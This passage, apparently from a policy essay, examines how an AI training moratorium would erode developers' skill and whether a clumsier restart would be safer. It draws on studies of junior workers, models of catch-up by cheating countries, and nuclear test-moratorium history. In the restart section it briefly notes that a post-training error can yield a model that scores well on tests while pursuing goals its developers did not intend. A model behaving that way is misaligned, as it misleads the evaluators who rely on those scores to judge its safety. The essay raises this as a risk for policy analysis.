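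New hardware would add to the difficulty. AI chips last only a few years, so the machines of 2026 would be scrap by 2036, and even a perfect copy of the old software would have to be adapted to their replacements. As in Y-12's new plant, nearly everything would have changed at once, so a team that saw poor results would have many possible causes to check. This problem would be smaller under the draft agreement than under a ban on training alone, because the agreement would also require chip designers to stop.

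Teams would also have dispersed, and rehiring their members would not restore the habit of consulting each other. If an old bug came back, for example, the person who saw its symptoms might not know to ask the colleague who remembered it.

Human skill may be declining even without a moratorium. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's experts get good results from AI because they learned their trade before it existed, by struggling with hard problems and being corrected. Junior staff now let a model do much of that work. The commentary cites a study of American payroll records in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 16% relative to other workers, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Firms that hire fewer young people now will have fewer of them to draw on as senior experts in fifteen years.

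*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model of the same process. Novices do routine work for experts and pick up tacit knowledge by watching them. When experts automate the routine work, they benefit immediately, but fewer novices learn from them. In the model, if AI takes over 30% of entry-level tasks, long-run growth in American output per person falls by about 0.35 percentage points a year. Tools that give people an expert's advice on demand can make up part of the loss, but they also give novices less reason to learn.

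Neither work is about AI laboratories, and there seems to be no public measurement of whether their junior researchers are learning less. The employment figures don't measure skill. Some evidence points the other way. Brookings describes a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which AI assistance made novices and low-skilled workers 34% more productive, apparently by passing on what the best agents knew. But business consultants who used AI on a task it could not solve did about 19 percentage points worse than those who worked without it, because they believed its confidently worded wrong answers.

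AI researchers probably face both effects. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies say AI writes a substantial part of their code, so a junior engineer can already contribute to a training run without learning to find the bugs alone. If this continues, fewer people will be able to train a model unaided in 2035 than in 2026. That would hardly matter while the models were running, but if governments switched them off during a halt, they would remove most of the working skill in a day. In that case, a late halt could do more lasting damage to know-how than an early one.

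An AI model that stopped learning in 2026 would know nothing from experience about the machines of 2046, and by then its users might not know enough to correct it. It could still read manuals, so Brookings probably overstates the problem when it argues that AI would be largely useless in a new programming language until people had written a lot of code in it.

### Whether a clumsier restart would be safer

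Lost skill would slow a restart, and people who fear an overhang might welcome that. Inspectors and safety researchers would have more time to study each new model. Fewer developers would be ready to race on the first day, which would ease Ord's concern. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped for a similar effect in disarmament, where a country's effort to relearn how to build nuclear weapons might give others time to notice.

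An inexperienced team's mistakes could be dangerous. Most pretraining errors only waste money, because they make a model worse than it should be and tests soon expose the problem. Post-training errors can produce a very capable model that scores well but does something other than what its developers wanted. A returning team would get fast, clear feedback on capability but slow, unreliable feedback on safety, so it would probably relearn how to make powerful models before it relearned how to tell when one was misbehaving. It might also be overconfident, as weapons designers became during the 1958–1961 test moratorium.

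In Gan's model, moving slowly is not safer by itself. The scenario gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. A one-year pause at the start lowers that chance by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory restarts with more computing power and so spends less time with dangerous models before building their successors. A laboratory that had lost skill would move more slowly and lose some of that benefit. But Gan assumes that the danger of each advance depends on how far capabilities move, not how fast, and the result could reverse if speed itself were dangerous. The model also doesn't account for who does the work, and an unpractised team would probably make each advance riskier.

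The loss of skill would also favour countries that cheated. Everyone who obeyed a moratorium would get out of practice, while a secret project would keep its team together and working. Gan calculates how long a country that starts six months behind would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. It would need twelve months if it began cheating at once, but less than six if it began after two years, because its computing power would have grown in the meantime. The calculation does not include any loss of skill in either country. In practice, the country that discovered the cheating would have to respond with people who had not trained a frontier model for years. Keeping a few teams at work on permitted, inspected training runs would reduce that disadvantage, though rivals might suspect those teams of preparing to break the agreement.
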